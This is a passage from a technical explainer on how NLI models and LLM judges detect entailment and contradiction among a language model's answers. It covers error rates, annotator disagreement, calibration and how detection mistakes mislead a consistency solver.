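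Small factual differences may also be harder to detect. When He and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to return a consistent list in one step, its F1 was 98.9 on FEVER but 61.1 on VitaminC. They suggest that VitaminC is harder because its contradictions come from small edits to Wikipedia articles. But when QXR used the same model to judge groups of claims, F1 on VitaminC was 97.6, so the model could detect most of these conflicts if asked a simpler question.

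Whether two statements contradict each other can depend on context. SNLI treats "A little girl in a lush green field" and "A little girl rides her ox in a desert" as contradictory because both sentences are supposed to describe the same scene. As separate statements about the world, both could be true. "Asia" and "Africa" are both correct answers to "Name a continent", but they conflict as answers to "Which continent is largest?"

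*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) reports that adding the question to an NLI model's input made the model fail to detect entailment even between nearly identical answers, because its training data had not used that format. ConCoRD instead turns each question and answer into a complete statement, which keeps the context in a format that NLI models were trained on.

### Direction and contradictory verdicts

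"In the 1920s" entails "in the early 20th century", but not vice versa. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why a system should keep the direction of an entailment. Otherwise, it may treat a precise answer and a vaguer one as disagreeing. The same problem occurred in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, where several answers named Canberra as Australia's capital and then added invented details. A short answer does not entail those details, so the system counted the answers as different even though they agreed on Canberra.

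If one statement contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first, so a detector should label the pair the same way in either order. Dong and colleagues ran an NLI model on pairs of sampled answers, and its contradiction labels were symmetric 92.8% of the time. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models violated this symmetry in about 10% of cases.

Dong and colleagues also checked chains of entailments. If A entails B and B entails C, then A must entail C, and the NLI model's judgments were consistent with this rule 97% of the time. These rates don't measure accuracy, because a detector that labeled every pair an entailment would pass the chain test perfectly.

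Srikanth and Rudinger tested a different kind of consistency by splitting sentences into smaller claims. In one example, a caption describes a father and daughter riding a lawn mower, and the sentence compared with it is "two men cut grass by hand". That sentence includes the claims that there are two people, they are men, and they cut by hand. If the whole sentence contradicts the caption, at least one of its claims must contradict it. GPT-4o's labels broke rules like this in 12% of cases and GPT-3.5-turbo's in 26%.

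Splitting a sentence into smaller claims, judging each one, and combining the results was usually less accurate than judging the whole sentence. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.3%. In *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), accuracy on sentences with two facts fell from 88.4% to 77.1%. A sentence counts as entailed only if every part is, so a model that wrongly rejects one part misses the entailment.

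### When people disagree about the label

Annotators disagree on the label for some sentence pairs, and NLI benchmarks often settle these cases by majority vote, a practice that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls "entailment by democracy". The vote shows how people use language but not whether an inference is valid.

People may disagree about how much certainty entailment requires. For example, a caption about people sitting around a table makes it plausible that they are having a work meeting, but Srikanth and Rudinger point out that learning the people are toddlers weakens the inference. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) uses a separate label, "implied", for this weaker kind of support. A revision system could give implied relations much less weight than strict entailments.

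Annotators can also disagree because of background knowledge. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) shows that an entailment can depend on facts that neither sentence contains, using the example of "Paris is in a European country" and "France is a European country". The first entails the second only for someone who knows that Paris is in France. An annotator who relies only on the two sentences could reasonably choose "neither".

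Models tend to disagree with people on the same texts that people label differently from one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers text labelling in general rather than NLI specifically, found this pattern in 13 models. The models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. Some of a detector's apparent errors may therefore be defensible readings.

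A majority label can also make a relation look more certain than it is. If 60% of annotators call a pair an entailment, the benchmark counts "entailment" as correct, though the other 40% would reject the rule that a solver then enforces. Keeping the whole distribution of labels would preserve this information. But *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews earlier work in which language models' label distributions only partly matched human disagreement.

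### A hundred answers and 4,950 pairs

A batch of 100 answers forms 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. Suppose that 1% of them, about 50, are truly related. Suppose also that the detector finds 90% of the related pairs and wrongly reports a relation in 2% of the others. Then

true relations reported = 0.90 × 49.5 = about 45

false relations reported = 0.02 × 4,900.5 = about 98

Only 45 of the 143 reported relations are right, or 31%.

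The 1% figure is an assumption. BeliefBank's statements about a single animal would have many more relations among them than answers to 100 unrelated questions. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared models' answers with human answers to the same questions, and an NLI model found neither entailment nor contradiction in 86% to 90% of cases. Answers to different questions are probably related even less often.

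The share of reported conflicts that are real depends heavily on how common conflicts are. In *ConflictScore*, 97% of the conflicts GPT-5.4-mini reported were real, but its scores imply that more than half of the test cases contained a conflict. If only 1% of pairs conflicted and its error rates stayed the same, it would report about 45 real conflicts for every 184 false ones, so only 20% of the reported conflicts would be real. Its false-alarm rate might be lower on pairs about unrelated subjects, which should be easier to judge.

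A higher confidence threshold removes false relations but also loses true ones. The rates below the first row are invented to show the trade-off.

| Related pairs found | Other pairs wrongly flagged | True relations | False relations | Share right | Relations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 45 | 98 | 31% | 5 |
| 70% | 0.5% | 35 | 25 | 59% | 15 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 25 | 5 | 83% | 25 |

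Choosing likely pairs before running the detector can reduce false relations while losing fewer true ones. Suppose a search by topic keeps 300 pairs, including 45 of the related ones. With the original error rates, the detector reports about 41 true relations and 5 false ones, so 89% are right. Pairs on the same topic may be harder to judge, though. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of the unrelated pairs, it reports about 26 false relations, and only 61% of its reports are right. The search also discards five related pairs before the detector runs.

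### How each error changes the answers

A false relation can make the solver change a correct answer to a wrong one when the base model's answers violate it. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) gives an example in which a system decided that "A man is crying" entails "A man is screaming". If a base model correctly accepts the first statement and denies the second, with the confidences and rule weight from the penguin example, the solver flips the second answer, making it wrong. If the base model had accepted both statements, the false rule would not have changed either answer immediately, but it would have made the second harder to correct.

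A missed relation usually leaves an error in place, because the solver does not detect the conflict. It can also lead the solver to flip a correct answer that the relation would have supported, as would have happened in the pine example without the rule that trees are plants.

Reversing an entailment can make a correct answer wrong or leave a wrong answer uncorrected. Suppose a bridge opened in 1908, and the base model correctly accepts "early 20th century" with confidence 0.95 and denies "1920s" with confidence 0.60. If the detector wrongly concludes that "early 20th century" entails "1920s" and gives this rule a weight of 0.80, the solver changes the second answer and dates the bridge to the 1920s. Now suppose the bridge opened in 1925, and the model accepts "1920s" but denies "early 20th century". These answers contradict each other, but they satisfy the reversed rule, so it doesn't reveal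 the error.

Mistaking a contradiction for an entailment is worse still. The system that linked crying to screaming also labelled "A man is speaking" as entailing "A man is silent". A solver using that relation would favour accepting both statements, although they cannot both be true.

### The same model as answerer and judge

Whether the same model should answer the questions and judge the relations between the answers depends on the purpose. To test whether a model contradicts itself by its own standards, a system must use that model to judge the relations, as REFLEX does. A separate judge is generally safer for correcting factual errors, because a model that misclassifies bats as birds may answer that a bat is a bird and also accept the rule "if X is a bat, then X is a bird", which would support the error.

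Asking a model the same question repeatedly often fails to expose errors of this kind. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers to each question in TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Disagreement among the answers barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.58, where guessing scores 0.50), because the models often gave the same misconception in all five answers.

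Using the answering model as the judge also brought no clear benefit in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether its own answers were equivalent, it agreed with the human annotator on 84% of pairs for ambiguous questions and 80% for unambiguous ones. The much smaller NLI model agreed on 85% and 89%. This test covered only sameness of meaning, so it doesn't show how often a model makes the same factual errors when answering and judging.

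The risk is smaller when the relation depends only on wording. A model needs no knowledge of sparrows to recognise that "a sparrow has feet" contradicts "a sparrow has no feet", but it needs some to judge whether being a sparrow entails having feet. Relations that depend only on wording can still be difficult if they involve negation, which gave recent models trouble in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

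### Reducing detection errors

Calibration adjusts confidence scores to match how often the detector is right, but it must account for how rare relations are. Suppose pairs scored 0.9 are related 90% of the time on a test where half of all pairs are related. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds of a relation by nine. If only 1% of pairs are related, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of about 8%. A system that used 0.9 as the rule's weight would therefore trust the detected relation far too much.

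Combining detectors helps most when their errors are independent. Suppose a relation is accepted only if two detectors both report it, each with the error rates from the 4,950-pair example. If their errors are independent, about 40 true relations and 2 false ones remain. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 49 false relations remain, and fewer than half of the accepted relations are correct. He and colleagues suggest consulting different models. They also suggest asking again or withholding a verdict when the score is close to the threshold, but they tested neither of these last two ideas.

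Checking a detector's labels for consistency can also help filter out errors. In Srikanth and Rudinger's tests, Llama 3 70B mislabelled 12.3% of the sentence pairs. Their figures imply that discarding the 16% of pairs on which its labels were inconsistent would have reduced the error rate to 6.8%. The same filter would have reduced GPT-4o's error rate less, from 11.5% to 9.8%.

Some systems check each pair in both orders and combine the scores. *RADAR* (2026) uses the geometric mean, the square root of the scores' product, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.3. This suits contradictions, which should hold in both orders, but it would give a low score to a true one-way entailment.

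Hoche and colleagues trained a comparison model on pairs of language models' answers to the same question, matching correct answers with other correct answers and with incorrect ones. Replacing the usual comparison method with this model improved uncertainty estimates in 120 of 126 tests. The best version had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. But the model scores only similarity, so a solver can't use it to determine which of two statements entails the other.

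Formal translation lets a solver deduce reliably, but a translation mistake still produces a false relation, as with Salla and colleagues' extracted formulas. In the example about crying, the solver's deduction was valid but relied on a link that should not have existed. But because the link is explicit, a person can find and remove it.

People can check a general rule once and reuse it for many answers, as in BeliefBank. Such rules may cover too few pairs, which might explain why ConCoRD did better with inferred relations. As a compromise, a detector could propose relations and people could check only those that would change an answer. In the 4,950-pair example, they would review at most 143 relations but would not recover the five the detector missed. People also make mistakes, and the annotators of SICK, an older NLI dataset, sometimes labelled sentence A as contradicting sentence B but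 not B as contradicting A.
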